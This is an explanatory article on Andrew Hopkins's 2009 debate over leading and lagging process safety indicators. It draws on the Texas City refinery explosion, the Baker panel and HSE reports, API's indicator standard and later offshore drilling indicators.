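# Andrew Hopkins and the 2009 debate over leading and lagging safety indicators

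## The Texas City explosion and the origins of the debate

A safety indicator is a measure that a company tracks over time to see how well it is managing safety. In 2009 the sociologist Andrew Hopkins published a six-page article, *Thinking about process safety indicators*, in the journal *Safety Science*, and researchers and practitioners replied to it in the same issue. They were discussing sites such as refineries, gas plants and chemical works, where one accident can kill many people. Specialists commonly sort indicators into "leading" and "lagging" ones. Loosely, leading indicators are meant to warn before harm occurs, and lagging indicators count what has already gone wrong. Hopkins argued that two influential documents used these words inconsistently, and that a company should care instead whether an indicator shows how well its controls against major accidents are working.

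One of the documents followed a 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, and the other grew out of earlier incidents at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland.

### The explosion and the two inquiries

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting part of a unit, including a 170-foot distillation tower, after a month of maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without drawing any off. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, and its readings misled the operators. At 1:04 p.m. the control screen showed 7.9 feet when the liquid was at 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

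The liquid spilled over into the pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight raised the pressure on the relief valves below. The valves opened for six minutes and sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. This design was antiquated and had no flare to burn off the discharge. The drum overflowed, and liquid shot out of the 113-foot stack, evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors in or around temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

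The Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, looked for the technical and organisational causes of the explosion. Its staff reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews. They looked beyond the refinery to BP's senior management in London and to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency with primary responsibility for worker safety. In August 2005, while still investigating, the Board urged BP to commission a second, independent inquiry. BP appointed a panel of eleven, led by the former Secretary of State James Baker.

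The Baker panel, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), assessed BP's safety culture and its corporate oversight of safety at all five of its American refineries. Its charter barred it from assigning blame or repeating the Board's search for root causes. Its remarks on indicators, which Hopkins later criticized, are therefore general advice on how a company should measure safety. The panel reported in January 2007 and the Board in March, and both found that BP had been relying on the wrong measure of safety.

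### Personal safety and process safety

Personal safety means preventing injuries from events such as falls, trips, electrocutions and vehicle accidents. These usually hurt one person at a time and have little to do with what the plant processes. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases that arise from the processing itself. In a refinery, the concerns are leaks, corrosion, metal fatigue and excessive pressure. Outside the United States, people sometimes call process safety asset integrity or technical integrity.

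Injury statistics mostly reflect personal safety, because everyday hazards cause most injuries and most deaths. The standard American figure, the recordable injury rate, is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year, at 2,000 hours each. A refinery can go decades without an explosion, so two refineries could report the same rate even if one had let its gauges and alarms decay. OSHA's version of the rate also leaves out deaths. BP's version included them but counted each death the same as any other recordable injury.

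Hopkins had made the point years earlier about Esso's gas plant at Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria, where an explosion in 1998 killed two workers. The plant had an impeccable lost-time injury rate, which counts injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, but Esso was managing its major hazards poorly. An unusual cold-temperature incident had occurred there before the explosion, and nobody treated it as the warning it was. Hopkins observed that no one in the airline industry would judge how well an airline was managing air safety by its lost-time injury rate.

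Hopkins's second example was Texas City. Before the explosion, the refinery's recordable injury rate was one third of the industry average, although several people had died at the site in the previous year. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the low rate had influenced decisions. A BP vice-president told investigators that executives had considered intervening further but held back because injury rates had improved. The refinery's business plan for 2005 warned that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Consultants who surveyed the workforce that winter heard that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe.

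These two cases show that a plant can have a good injury rate and dangerous process safety, but two cases can't show how often this happens. The argument also rests on how the rate is calculated, which explains why it would miss a decaying plant. The Board's review of OSHA adds evidence from a whole industry. After an explosion at a petrochemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people in 1989, OSHA acknowledged that the petrochemical industry had lower injury rates than the rest of manufacturing, and promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing where to inspect. But its national programme continued to favour workplaces with high injury rates. Between 1995 and the Texas City explosion, federal OSHA carried out no planned comprehensive process safety inspections at oil refineries.

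Some of the faith in injury rates goes back to the Heinrich triangle, which Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, proposed in the late 1920s. It has one major injury at the top, 29 minor injuries beneath it and 300 accidents without injury at the base. Andrew Hale, the safety scientist who later edited the *Safety Science* issue with Hopkins, argued in 2001 that many commentators had misread the triangle as showing that minor accidents are precursors of major ones. On that reading, a company that prevents sprains and cuts will eventually prevent explosions too. The inference fails where minor and major accidents have different causes, because better boots and handrails don't fix a faulty level gauge.

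A small event can still foreshadow a large one of the same kind. Before 2005, the stack that failed at Texas City had released flammable material in eight serious incidents. BP's databases had no record of three of them, and the site investigated only two as safety incidents. Anyone building a safety triangle for explosions at that unit would have needed to use events like these.

*Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues, 2019) reports that soon after the Second World War, researchers doubted that occupational accident rates could indicate process safety. According to the paper, the professional press moved away from using the rates this way only after the Texas City explosion, and some people were still doing so in 2019.

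### Controls, Swiss cheese and the bowtie

If injuries are the wrong thing to count, the natural alternative is to examine the plant's controls. A control, or barrier, is equipment or a procedure that stops an accident sequence or limits its effects. The high-level alarm on the Texas City tower was a control, as was the startup step that required operators to send liquid from the tower to storage.

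The British psychologist James Reason pictured such controls as slices of Swiss cheese in a row, each with holes in it. He traced many of the holes to decisions made by designers, procedure writers and top managers, and the effects of those decisions can lie dormant for a long time. An accident happens when the holes in successive slices line up. At Texas City the gauge gave a false reading, the second alarm did not sound, the drum was too small for what the relief valves sent into it, and people were working within reach of the blast. If any one of these had been different, the accident might have been smaller or might not have happened.

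A bowtie is a diagram of the same kind of sequence. The centre shows the event at which people lose control of the hazard, such as flammable liquid escaping from the stack. The left side shows the causes, such as an operator filling a tower whose outlet valve is shut, and the controls that should interrupt them, such as the alarm. The right side shows the consequences, including fire and explosion, and the controls that limit the harm. BP could have limited the harm by siting the trailers farther away or clearing nonessential staff from the area during the startup.

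Bowtie diagrams and Reason's Swiss cheese model differ over what counts as a barrier, as Swuste and colleagues point out. Engineers who draw bowties mean a physical thing that stops or slows the accident. They show training, procedures and permits separately, as the management work that keeps the physical barriers sound. Reason's slices include both. The level gauge at Texas City was a physical barrier, and it failed. The technicians who maintained it had no current data sheet for it, which was a failure of management work. The distinction matters for safety indicators because a company could count faulty gauges or lapses in maintaining them, and one count could change without the other.

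### The British guide

The second document that prompted Hopkins's paper was *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a step-by-step guide written jointly by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the Chemical Industries Association, the trade body for British chemical companies. HSE had investigated the incidents at Grangemouth, and one lesson of its report was that BP needed indicators specific to process safety, because personal safety figures do not reliably measure the risk of a major accident. HSE then began working with industry on what such indicators might look like, which led to the guide. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later found that BP had not adequately applied the lesson from Grangemouth at Texas City.

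The guide is for companies that already have a safety management system and want to know whether it still works. HSE wrote that most systems deteriorate over time, and that when a major incident reveals this, it often surprises senior managers who sincerely believed their controls were working. Audits can be too infrequent to catch a rapid change, or may check that the right system exists without checking what it achieves. HSE therefore asked companies to identify what could go wrong and which controls would prevent it, and then to find a way to measure regularly whether each control still worked.

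HSE's guide bases its indicators on "risk control systems", each of which is in effect a control together with the activities that maintain it. Examples include inspection and maintenance, and permits for hazardous work. HSE drew these systems as the slices in Reason's model, but cautioned that a bad enough failure in a single critical barrier may cause a major accident by itself. Companies were to set one leading and one lagging indicator for every critical system. HSE called this "dual assurance" and presented it as the guide's main novelty.

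Companies did not have to follow the guide, but HSE advised that those that did would normally be doing enough to comply with the law, and that its inspectors might cite it as good practice. The Baker panel cited the guide in support of using both leading and lagging indicators. The Board also drew on it, and repeated a comparison of relying only on lagging indicators, "such as injury rates or numbers of incidents", to driving with one's eyes on the rear-view mirror.

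That comparison conflates two criticisms of BP's figures, that they measured the wrong kind of hazard and that they were backward-looking. Hopkins treated the first as settled and wrote his paper about the second.

### From working paper to special issue

When the two American reports appeared, Hopkins was a professor of sociology at the Australian National University, attached to its research centre on occupational health and safety regulation. He was known for his studies of major accidents, especially *Lessons from Longford* (2000), which the Board cited in its analysis of BP.

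Hopkins's first version of the paper, *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* (2007), is a university working paper dated May 2007, four months after the Baker panel reported. He prepared it for an oil and gas industry conference in Manchester that November. The journal version has the same title and repeats the analysis of the two documents almost word for word, but its opening is stronger. In the working paper, Hopkins asserted the difference between personal and process safety in a few sentences. For the journal, he added Longford, the comparison with airlines and Hale's remark about the Heinrich triangle. He also explained what the disputed words mean in personal safety, where he found them less troublesome. A lagging indicator there is generally an injury or fatality rate, and a leading indicator measures some part of the safety management system, such as how often audits take place.

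Hopkins and Hale built the April 2009 issue of *Safety Science* around the paper. The issue had about twenty contributions (later writers have given the number as nineteen and as more than twenty), including comments by Hale and by the Norwegian safety researcher Urban Kjellén. A reply from Hopkins closed the exchange.

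## How Hopkins showed that the labels are inconsistent

### Two distinctions, four combinations

Hopkins began *Thinking about process safety indicators* by distinguishing whether an indicator concerns personal or process safety from whether it leads or lags. He drew a two-by-two table and left the cells empty because he meant only to show that all four combinations can exist. The examples below come from his article and from the report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (the Baker panel).

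| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | How often safety audits take place | Injury rate |
| Process safety | Share of equipment overdue for inspection | Number of losses of containment |

Hopkins accused the panel of sometimes confusing the distinction between personal and process safety with the distinction between leading and lagging indicators. The panel had written that BP's reliance on "lagging, after-the-fact indicators" made it harder for the company to detect deteriorating process safety. But BP relied mainly on injury rates, and Hopkins argued that these misled managers because they measured personal safety, not because they lagged. A leading indicator of personal safety, such as the frequency of safety audits, would have been no better.

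The panel's own evidence supports him. In 2003 BP's central safety staff told a committee of the board that they would monitor two process safety measures, overdue inspections and losses of containment. The panel classed overdue inspections as leading and losses of containment as lagging. The next annual report to the committee contained neither measure. BP's figures for 2004 show 1,788 overdue inspections at Texas City, so the company had a leading indicator of process safety that showed poor performance, but its managers were not using it. The panel did write, eight pages before the passage Hopkins criticized, that injury rates do not adequately measure the risk of major accidents. It understood the difference but overlooked it when summing up what BP had done wrong.

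### Four meanings in the Baker report

Hopkins then tried to work out what the panel meant by "leading" and "lagging". He considered four possible meanings and found none satisfactory.

On the most natural definition, lagging indicators measure harm and leading indicators measure its precursors. People generally use the words this way for personal safety. The Baker panel seemed to agree when it linked lagging indicators to process-related injuries, incidents and property damage. But the examples it then gave were losses of containment and failures of safety-critical instruments and alarms. These are precursors, because a leak may disperse without hurting anyone and an alarm can fail when nothing else goes wrong.

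Hopkins inferred a possible definition from the panel's examples, though the panel never proposed it. Under this definition, lagging indicators count failures of any sort, harmful or not, and leading indicators are everything else. He rejected it because people do not normally call every failure a lagging indicator. His examples were processes that stray outside their safe limits and failures to follow procedures, and he complained that nobody had made clear where to draw the line. On safe limits, at least, usage was less settled than he implied. In *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators to Ensure the Effective Management*, three HSE specialists, Travers, Beckett and Carter (2008), recommended such events as lagging indicators, including excess pressure in a reactor and excess temperature in a furnace. Their advice contradicts Hopkins's example but supports his larger case, because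 it shows specialists drawing the line in different places.

Hopkins also asked what a lagging indicator lags behind. The usual answer is the company's safety management, because the indicator reflects past work and cannot describe the present state of the system. The panel complained that lagging indicators suggest corrective action only after an accident. Yet it also recommended that BP start with a lagging index of fires, explosions, hazardous releases and process-related injuries. If a fall in that index would show that BP was managing safety better, an after-the-fact figure can be a good indicator. Hopkins thought the real issue was whether the events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate.

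Hopkins overstated the panel's enthusiasm for the index. He wrote that the panel considered it the single most important indicator for BP to adopt, but the panel described it as temporary and wanted leading indicators alongside it. However, his objection requires only that the panel thought a lagging figure was informative, and it clearly did.

The remaining meaning distinguishes indicators by how a company gathers its information. Lagging indicators come from reactive monitoring, in which the company records unwanted events such as gas releases, while leading indicators come from active monitoring through planned inspections and tests. The panel's example of a leading indicator was the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection.

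Hopkins objected that this percentage measures activity, which is not necessarily safety. A plant might fall behind with its tests while all its equipment works, or do every test on time and find that many items fail. Active monitoring therefore shows both whether people did the tests by the due date and whether the equipment passed. Hopkins called timeliness an input measure and the failure rate an output measure. He wrote that both matter, but the panel had given examples only of inputs.

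The panel conceded that equipment can fail even when inspections are up to date. Its findings at BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State show that a good timeliness figure can mean little. Cherry Point reported no overdue inspections from 2000 to 2004 and only five in 2005, but the panel's technical consultants found overdue inspections of vessels and pipes there. They also judged that the refinery was not testing its relief valves often enough, and a refinery that schedules few tests will rarely have overdue ones.

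Timeliness figures also depend on what people choose to count. For 2005, BP's refinery at Whiting, Indiana, reported 250 piping systems overdue for inspection. The backlog was 51,870 when counted by the points where inspectors measure pipe wall thickness.

The split between active and reactive monitoring also doesn't fit the panel's own examples. A technician who finds a broken alarm during a planned test is doing active monitoring, so a count of such alarms should be a leading indicator. But the panel listed alarm failures as lagging, without asking how anyone discovered them.

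### Three classifications in the British guide

HSE avoided some of these problems by defining "leading" and "lagging" relative to a single control. Under its guide, a company decides what each control should achieve, then chooses a lagging indicator that shows whether the control achieved it and leading indicators for the activities that keep the control working. A failed alarm can then count as lagging even if nothing leaked and nobody was hurt, because the alarm did not achieve its purpose.

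Hopkins sorted the guide's indicators into three types:

- Type A measures count safety activity carried out, such as the share of alarm tests done on schedule.
- Type B measures count failures found by that activity, such as the share of alarms that fail their tests.
- Type C measures count failures in use, such as alarms that stay silent when operators need them.

He then asked which types were leading and which were lagging, and found three different answers in the guide.

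One set of labels comes from HSE's formal definitions. A leading indicator identifies failings "discovered during routine checks", and a lagging indicator reveals failings "discovered following an incident or adverse event". Under these definitions, type B is leading and type C is lagging. Type A has no label, because doing a test on time is not a failing.

Most of HSE's examples follow a different rule, under which types A and B are both leading and type C is lagging. The guide's two leading indicators for inspection and maintenance are the share of maintenance actions completed on time (type A) and the share of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when inspected or tested (type B).

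The last answer comes from HSE's description of leading indicators as measures of "process or inputs" and lagging indicators as signs that a control has not delivered its desired outcome. The guide's lagging indicator for alarms fits this description because it counts alarms that fail to operate as designed, "either in use or during testing". By this description, types B and C are both lagging.

The guide supports Hopkins on type B, but he was unfair about type A. Three paragraphs before the formal definitions, HSE wrote that a leading indicator depends on regular checks that people are carrying out "key actions or activities" properly. Checking that they do their tests on time is one such check. Hopkins quoted HSE's next sentence, about inputs, but left out the one about checks. With that sentence included, HSE's definitions make both types A and B leading, which matches most of the examples.

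The conflict over type B is sharper than Hopkins reported. HSE lists the percentage of alarms that activate at the right point as a possible leading indicator. On the same page, it lists the number of alarms that fail in use or in testing as a possible lagging indicator. A company would get much of the data for both from the same tests, counting the passes for the first and the failures for the second.

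HSE dropped the leading version from its final selection, but the selection is still inconsistent because it labels test results for alarms as lagging and those for emergency shutdown systems as leading. HSE explained that its alarm indicator would catch every failure, whether or not anything leaked, but did not explain why shutdown systems should be different.

### An example with 200 alarms

An invented example shows what difference the choice makes. Suppose a plant has 200 safety alarms and tests 190 of them on time during the year. Eight of the 190 fail the test, and three alarms fail when operators need them. The last three columns reproduce Hopkins's result.

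| Type of measure | Invented figure | Formal definition | Most examples | Input/outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safety activity carried out | 190 of 200 tested on time (95%) | Unclassified | Leading | Leading |
| B. Failures found by that activity | 8 of 190 fail the test (4.2%) | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| C. Failures in use | 3 fail when needed | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

If head office asks for the number of lagging failures, the plant manager could answer three or 11. The two figures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that the next year the technicians test more thoroughly and find 12 faulty alarms, and only one alarm fails in use. Lagging failures have either fallen from three to one or risen from 11 to 13. The plant has probably become safer, but a head office that sees only the rise from 11 to 13 would conclude that it has become less safe.

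### Incoherent, or only careless?

Hopkins showed that two documents used "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently, but this does not prove that the distinction is incoherent. The documents are also not independent evidence, because the Baker panel cited the British guide in its endnotes for its description of lagging indicators and for the example of failed alarms. Part of the panel's inconsistency therefore came from the guide. HSE could have fixed most of the guide by moving failed alarm tests into the leading column. Types A and B would then have been leading and type C lagging almost throughout, and Hopkins himself called that grouping reasonable.

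Carelessness only partly explains the trouble with type B, though. When a technician finds a dead alarm in a planned test, the result is leading in the sense that the company learned of the fault before anyone needed the alarm. It is also lagging, in the sense that the alarm had already failed and would have stayed silent in an emergency. The first meaning depends on how the company found the failure, and the second on what the failure shows about the control. The distinction is ambiguous rather than incoherent, because a company can use the words consistently if it picks one of these meanings.

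Hopkins saw little point in looking for a consistent definition, because people use the terms to draw attention to different things in different contexts. He did not claim that such a definition was impossible.

HSE's method gives a reason to disagree, since it depends on comparing leading and lagging indicators. HSE advised that if the leading indicators are on target but the lagging one is poor, the control is probably ineffective. If the leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is satisfactory, the company is probably measuring something too remote from the control. To make this comparison, a company needs some distinction between what its people do and what they achieve.

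However, the comparison is misleading when failed tests count as leading indicators. If many of a plant's alarms fail their tests but none has yet failed in use, then by HSE's rule the plant should suspect that it is measuring the wrong thing, when it may just have been lucky. The useful distinction is between type A and the other two types, and a company could make that distinction without using the words "leading" and "lagging".

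HSE's own specialists came to attach little importance to the labels. Travers and colleagues advised companies not to get "too concerned" about how to label an indicator, because they could spend a lot of time deciding. In the slides *SPIs Experience in Major Hazard Industries*, Travers (2025) wrote that the distinction "causes confusion" and that getting the right information matters most. Travers still used both words, "leading" for indicators of critical activities that people must carry out and "lagging" for indicators of critical deviations from the desired outcome, which is close to the input/outcome reading.

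Hopkins called the guide innovative because HSE had attached indicators to individual controls, and he thought it showed admirably how a company could check that its controls were working. The idea of judging indicators by what they reveal about controls was therefore in print before his paper. HSE had also anticipated his complaint about timeliness. It rejected progress with the inspection schedule as a maintenance indicator because the performance of the equipment was "much closer to the desired outcome". Hopkins thought HSE had identified all three types of measure clearly and became inconsistent only when it sorted them into two groups.

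## What Hopkins proposed to measure instead

### Choosing what to count

Hopkins wanted companies to choose indicators that show how well each control against a major accident is working. He ranked failures in use (type C) highest of the three types of measure he had found in the British guide. If an alarm stays silent when operators need it, one control has already failed and fewer remain to prevent an accident. A company should therefore count such failures and try to reduce them, provided they happen often enough to give a meaningful rate.

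In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins advised companies to work back from the accident until they reached something frequent enough to count, and to go no further. If one kind of event is too rare, the company should turn to something earlier, such as failed tests or overdue maintenance. He had seen companies work this way without worrying about which indicators were leading. They tracked leaks, unplanned shutdowns, late maintenance, failed tests and bypassed safety devices.

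Hopkins preferred measures close to the harm because safety activity can increase without making anyone safer. By his figure, well over 10,000 miners a year were dying in Chinese coal mines. If the mines responded with more safety audits, people with no other information would be inclined to say that safety had improved. But if just as many miners kept dying, everyone would conclude that it had not. This example is easy because the mines could count the deaths they wanted to prevent, whereas a refinery trying to prevent explosions can usually count only leaks.

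### The zoom effect

Whether an event is common enough to be a useful measure depends on how many sites one looks at, which Hopkins called the zoom effect. A regulator can use the fatality rate to judge an industry, and a very large company may be able to use its own. A single site may go many years without a death, so its managers need to measure something more frequent, such as injuries for personal safety or losses of containment for process safety. Because a measure's usefulness depends on scale in this way, Hopkins thought the distinction between leading and lagging indicators largely irrelevant.

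A simple model, which Hopkins did not use, shows how much frequency matters. If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, and chance alone makes it vary by roughly its square root. The typical size of a chance difference between two years, called the standard error of the difference, is the square root of the sum of the two counts.

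Texas City had 399 losses of containment in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. The rise over the two years was 208, with a standard error of √(399 + 607), or about 32. Chance almost never produces a rise more than six times its standard error. *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, which Hopkins wrote in 2011, gives the example of a site that goes from one loss of containment to two. That is a rise of 100%, but the standard error is 1.7, so chance could easily explain it. A rise from 100 to 200 is also 100%, but it would be alarming.

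Major accidents are far rarer. A site that averages one every 50 years has a 90% chance of having none in the next five years (e^−0.1). If its risk doubles, the chance is still 82% (e^−0.2), so a manager can learn almost nothing from five accident-free years about whether the risk has doubled. Even at the doubled risk, it would take about 75 years for the chance of having no accidents to fall to 5%. But an industry with 500 such sites would average 50 accidents in five years at the lower risk and 100 at the higher, and a regulator would almost certainly notice the difference.

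The spill figures still need careful reading, because a plain count gives a dripping flange the same weight as a vapour cloud. Leaks may also come in clusters, for instance when one corroded line fails repeatedly. If they came in groups of four, the standard error for Texas City would double to about 63, but the rise would still be more than three times that. The count also depends on exposure, since a refinery that runs harder or restarts its units more often has more chances to leak.

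Under-reporting could be the most serious problem with the leak counts. If workers had reported 60% of leaks in 2002 and 91% in 2004, the true number would have been about 665 in both years. However, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the refinery's mechanical availability, the share of time its equipment was fit to run, also fell between 2002 and 2004, which makes a real increase in leaks more likely.

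A site total has a further weakness by Hopkins's own standard, because it does not show which control is failing. A failed alarm does not raise the leak count until something overflows. His advice to stop at the first countable event could leave a company with a good overall rate and no knowledge of its individual controls. In the drilling paper he avoided this by asking companies to count the frequent events and also to have an indicator for every barrier on their bowtie diagrams.

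### Warnings too rare to count

Some warnings, like the cold-temperature incident at Longford, happen only once, so they can't be expressed as a rate, and a manager who waits for a trend will act too late. Hopkins thought companies must look for such events and act on them, but that this was no reason to make them performance indicators.

Coal mines in Queensland, Australia, have a procedure that fits this case. Three disasters near the town of Moura killed 36 miners between 1975 and 1994, and mines there must now write "trigger action response plans". Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant and former British regulator, described these plans in *Progress on Process Safety Indicators*, a discussion paper for the CSB. Each plan defines normal conditions for a particular hazard, lists departures from them and states who must do what in response. Water seeping from a coal face, for example, may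 be an early sign of a flood. The actions become more drastic as the signs get worse, up to evacuating the mine.

One occurrence is enough to trigger a response, so the mine does not need a rate. Wilkinson also thought that deciding in advance would make it harder for a crew to explain a bad sign away. But the plans can only list signs that somebody has foreseen, and Hopkins was most concerned about unusual, ill-defined warnings.

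### Pay and the temptation to manage the measure

Staff at the Texas City refinery recorded leaks, but managers did not act when the number rose by half. Hopkins concluded that indicators are worth having only if someone senior is held accountable for them, and that the obvious way to do this is to tie that person's pay to the indicators.

BP's bonus scheme for most of the Texas City workforce weighted "cost leadership" at 50% and safety at 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the scheme's only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. Senior managers had individual contracts in which health, safety and environmental measures together typically made up less than 20%, and none of these measures concerned process safety.

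Hopkins was struck that such a small weight seemed to work. In 2004 the injury rate improved so much that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce, although three people had died at the site that year. He suggested that a bonus acts as praise as well as money, especially for top executives, whose shares may be worth far more to them than the bonus. But he wrote only that the scheme had driven down the "reported" accident rate. After a fire in March 2004, a BP investigation team at the refinery concluded that the site's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes".

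The CSB had further evidence that Hopkins did not use. Until 2003 the bonus formula included the share of process safety corrective tasks that the refinery had marked as done. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The refinery's process safety manager said it had fallen since BP removed the measure from the formula. Hopkins's argument would predict this fall, but BP was also pressing the refinery to cut spending in those years, so pay may not be the whole explanation.

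The Baker panel wanted BP to tie a "significant proportion" of refinery managers' and supervisors' pay, and of other workers' bonuses, to process safety goals. It also gave a formula for its recommended index of process incidents. BP would add up the incidents and injuries, counting each death as ten, then divide by the hours worked and multiply by 200,000. In the panel's example, a plant with 400 employees has a count of 32 for the year and scores 8.0. A fire that kills one person and seriously injures another accounts for 12 of the 32. Because the total is divided by hours worked, the plant could lower its score by employing more people.

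Hopkins supported linking pay to process safety but warned that it gives people a reason to manage the indicator instead of the hazard. He thought measures of activity were especially vulnerable. A manager whose bonus depends on how many people complete a course can shorten the course, and one whose bonus depends on closing audit actions can close them carelessly. Hopkins argued that this is dangerous because managers can do it in good conscience, whereas understating how often equipment fails takes some dishonesty.

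Failure counts are easier to manipulate than that suggests. A technician can lower the failure rate by testing less thoroughly, without falsifying anything. In the drilling paper, Hopkins conceded that companies can also manipulate losses of containment. Engineers calculate the weight of a release from estimates of the pressure, the duration and the size of the hole. If a release of 500 kilograms counts and one of 490 does not, an engineer can choose a figure at the lower end of the plausible range and still feel honest.

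People also fail to report accidents. Wilkinson cited an inquiry which estimated that Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's railway tracks, had failed to report 500 to 600 reportable accidents between 2005 and 2010. Most of the under-reporting came from staff and contractors who felt under pressure, and the company thought its safety efforts explained the falling numbers. These accidents involved personal safety, but managers who set targets for leaks could create the same pressure.

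By 2011 Hopkins was using a better test for indicators, asking how much the record depends on someone's judgement or willingness to report. He favoured events that are hard to hide and data that instruments record automatically.

When money depends on the number of fires, the word "fire" has to be defined. The Baker panel's definition included a short circuit in a 120-volt switch and soot inside a distillation tower where nobody had seen a flame, but excluded a fire in an office rubbish bin and rags smouldering in a pump house. Hopkins quoted much of this list to show that failures are not straightforward to count, although he still thought they were a more meaningful measure than activities.

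He also wanted each senior manager's goals to cover things that manager controls. A personnel manager can do little about gas leaks but can make sure that safety-critical jobs are properly staffed. Such goals need not be numerical. In one company Hopkins had studied, the chief executive graded each senior manager's objectives as "meets most", "achieves all", "exceeds most" or "exceeds all", and set pay accordingly. This method gives managers no number to game, but it depends on a demanding chief executive. The scale, as Hopkins quoted it, also has no grade for a manager who misses most objectives.

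Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, later raised a broader doubt about individual performance pay in a booklet on indicators. It summarized research as showing that such pay generally improves results in simple, boring jobs and harms them in complex, interesting ones. This research is relevant to refineries because running one safely is surely complex.

### The American standard

In its Texas City report, the CSB had asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil and gas industry's trade association, to work with the main refinery workers' union to develop a standard set of process safety indicators. API's Recommended Practice 754, published in April 2010, arranges indicators in a four-tier pyramid, with the worst events at the top. The gas thresholds below come from the 2010 edition.

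| Tier | What companies count | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger or more harmful losses of containment | 500 kg of flammable gas; any release that causes a lost-time injury | Public reporting |
| 2 | Lesser losses of containment | 50 kg of flammable gas | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to controls that stop short of Tiers 1 and 2 | Exceeding a safe operating limit; a failed test; a relief valve opening | Internal |
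| 4 | The working of the safety management system | Training and hazard reviews completed on time | Internal |

Hopkins applied his own rule to the pyramid, saying that a company or large site with many Tier 1 and Tier 2 events should concentrate on reducing them, and one with few should look to Tiers 3 and 4. The middle tiers are still hard to label as leading or lagging. *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the American chemical engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), treats Tier 1 as lagging and Tier 4 as leading, but calls the line between Tiers 3 and 4 "indistinct".

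Later editions dealt with some of the weaknesses of plain counts. The third, in 2021, required companies to weight events by severity. API (2026) announced the fourth and current edition on 6 August 2026, with clearer definitions, a better assessment of how dangerous unignited releases are, and cost thresholds adjusted for inflation. In the second edition, a fire that cost the company $100,000 counted as Tier 1. If the threshold stays fixed while repair costs rise, the same fire will eventually move up a tier. Raising the threshold prevents this, but it may also reduce the number of Tier 1 events in a year when no plant has become safer.

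The CSB had also wanted government, environmental groups and independent scientists to help write these definitions. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), API had invited broad participation, but the drafting committee included no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups. The CSB still accepted the standard as an adequate alternative to what it had asked for.

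Wilkinson objected to the emphasis on consequences. If two people slip on the same oily step and only one fractures a skull, the injury rate includes one accident, although the hazard was identical. Counting releases by their size or effects depends on luck in the same way. His criticism applies more to the tiers that companies report publicly than to Hopkins, who also wanted to count failed controls even when nothing escaped.

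### From refineries to drilling rigs

In the month API published its standard, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing eleven people on the Deepwater Horizon rig. Hopkins wrote his drilling paper for the CSB's inquiry into the accident. He argued that counting losses of containment, though useful at a refinery, is a poor way to gauge the risk of a blowout. Some wells routinely give off gas during drilling, and one witness from the rig had become "somewhat immune" to the alarms. Hopkins wanted rigs to count the occasions when this gas reached dangerous levels because it can catch fire, but its presence is not a sign of a coming blowout. Oil spills on rigs tend to come from burst hydraulic hoses, so they are a poor guide to blowout risk too.

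Blowouts were too rare to be a useful measure. The Gulf had 39 between 1992 and 2006, or between two and three a year. Hopkins therefore proposed counting "kicks", which are inflows of fluid from the surrounding rock into the well that can become blowouts if the crew does not control them. A single well may have too few kicks for a useful count, but a company or a regulator can track them across many wells, and crews cannot easily hide one. Deeper and more complex wells have kicks more often, so he suggested adjusting the figures for difficulty.

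He also proposed measuring how quickly crews respond to kicks. On the night of the blowout the drillers took about 40 minutes to recognize the kick, and a few weeks earlier another had gone unnoticed for 33 minutes. Rigs record these data automatically. For a single rig, the company could use the surprise drills that BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, already ran, in which they simulated a kick and timed the crew. He also suggested tracking failures of the cement that seals a well, because they had started 18 of the 39 blowouts. He recommended that the regulator require companies to report kicks, response times, cement failures and gas alarms.

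The Australian arm of the oil company PTTEP came closer to monitoring each control directly. After its Montara well blew out in 2009, it had front-line staff regularly report the condition of the barriers against major accidents, so that senior managers could see it. Wilkinson had seen the system used offshore and thought it made the barriers much more visible, but he gave no figures on whether it made them more reliable.

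### Norway's indicators

Norwegian regulations require petroleum companies to have indicators for trends in major accident risk and to report certain events to the regulator. When Hopkins compared national rules in 2011, Norway's list of events included all hydrocarbon leaks and all kicks, while the American rules did not require companies to report kicks. Norway also counted structural damage, drifting objects and ships on a collision course, which a standard based on leaks would miss. The Alexander Kielland accommodation platform broke up in the North Sea in 1980 because of a structural failure, with no loss of containment, and 123 people died.

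The regulator publishes national trends each year through a project called RNNP. The project combines precursor indicators, which track events such as leaks and kicks, with barrier indicators, which track how well controls perform (Zhen and Vinnem, 2025, *Eighth Lesson*).

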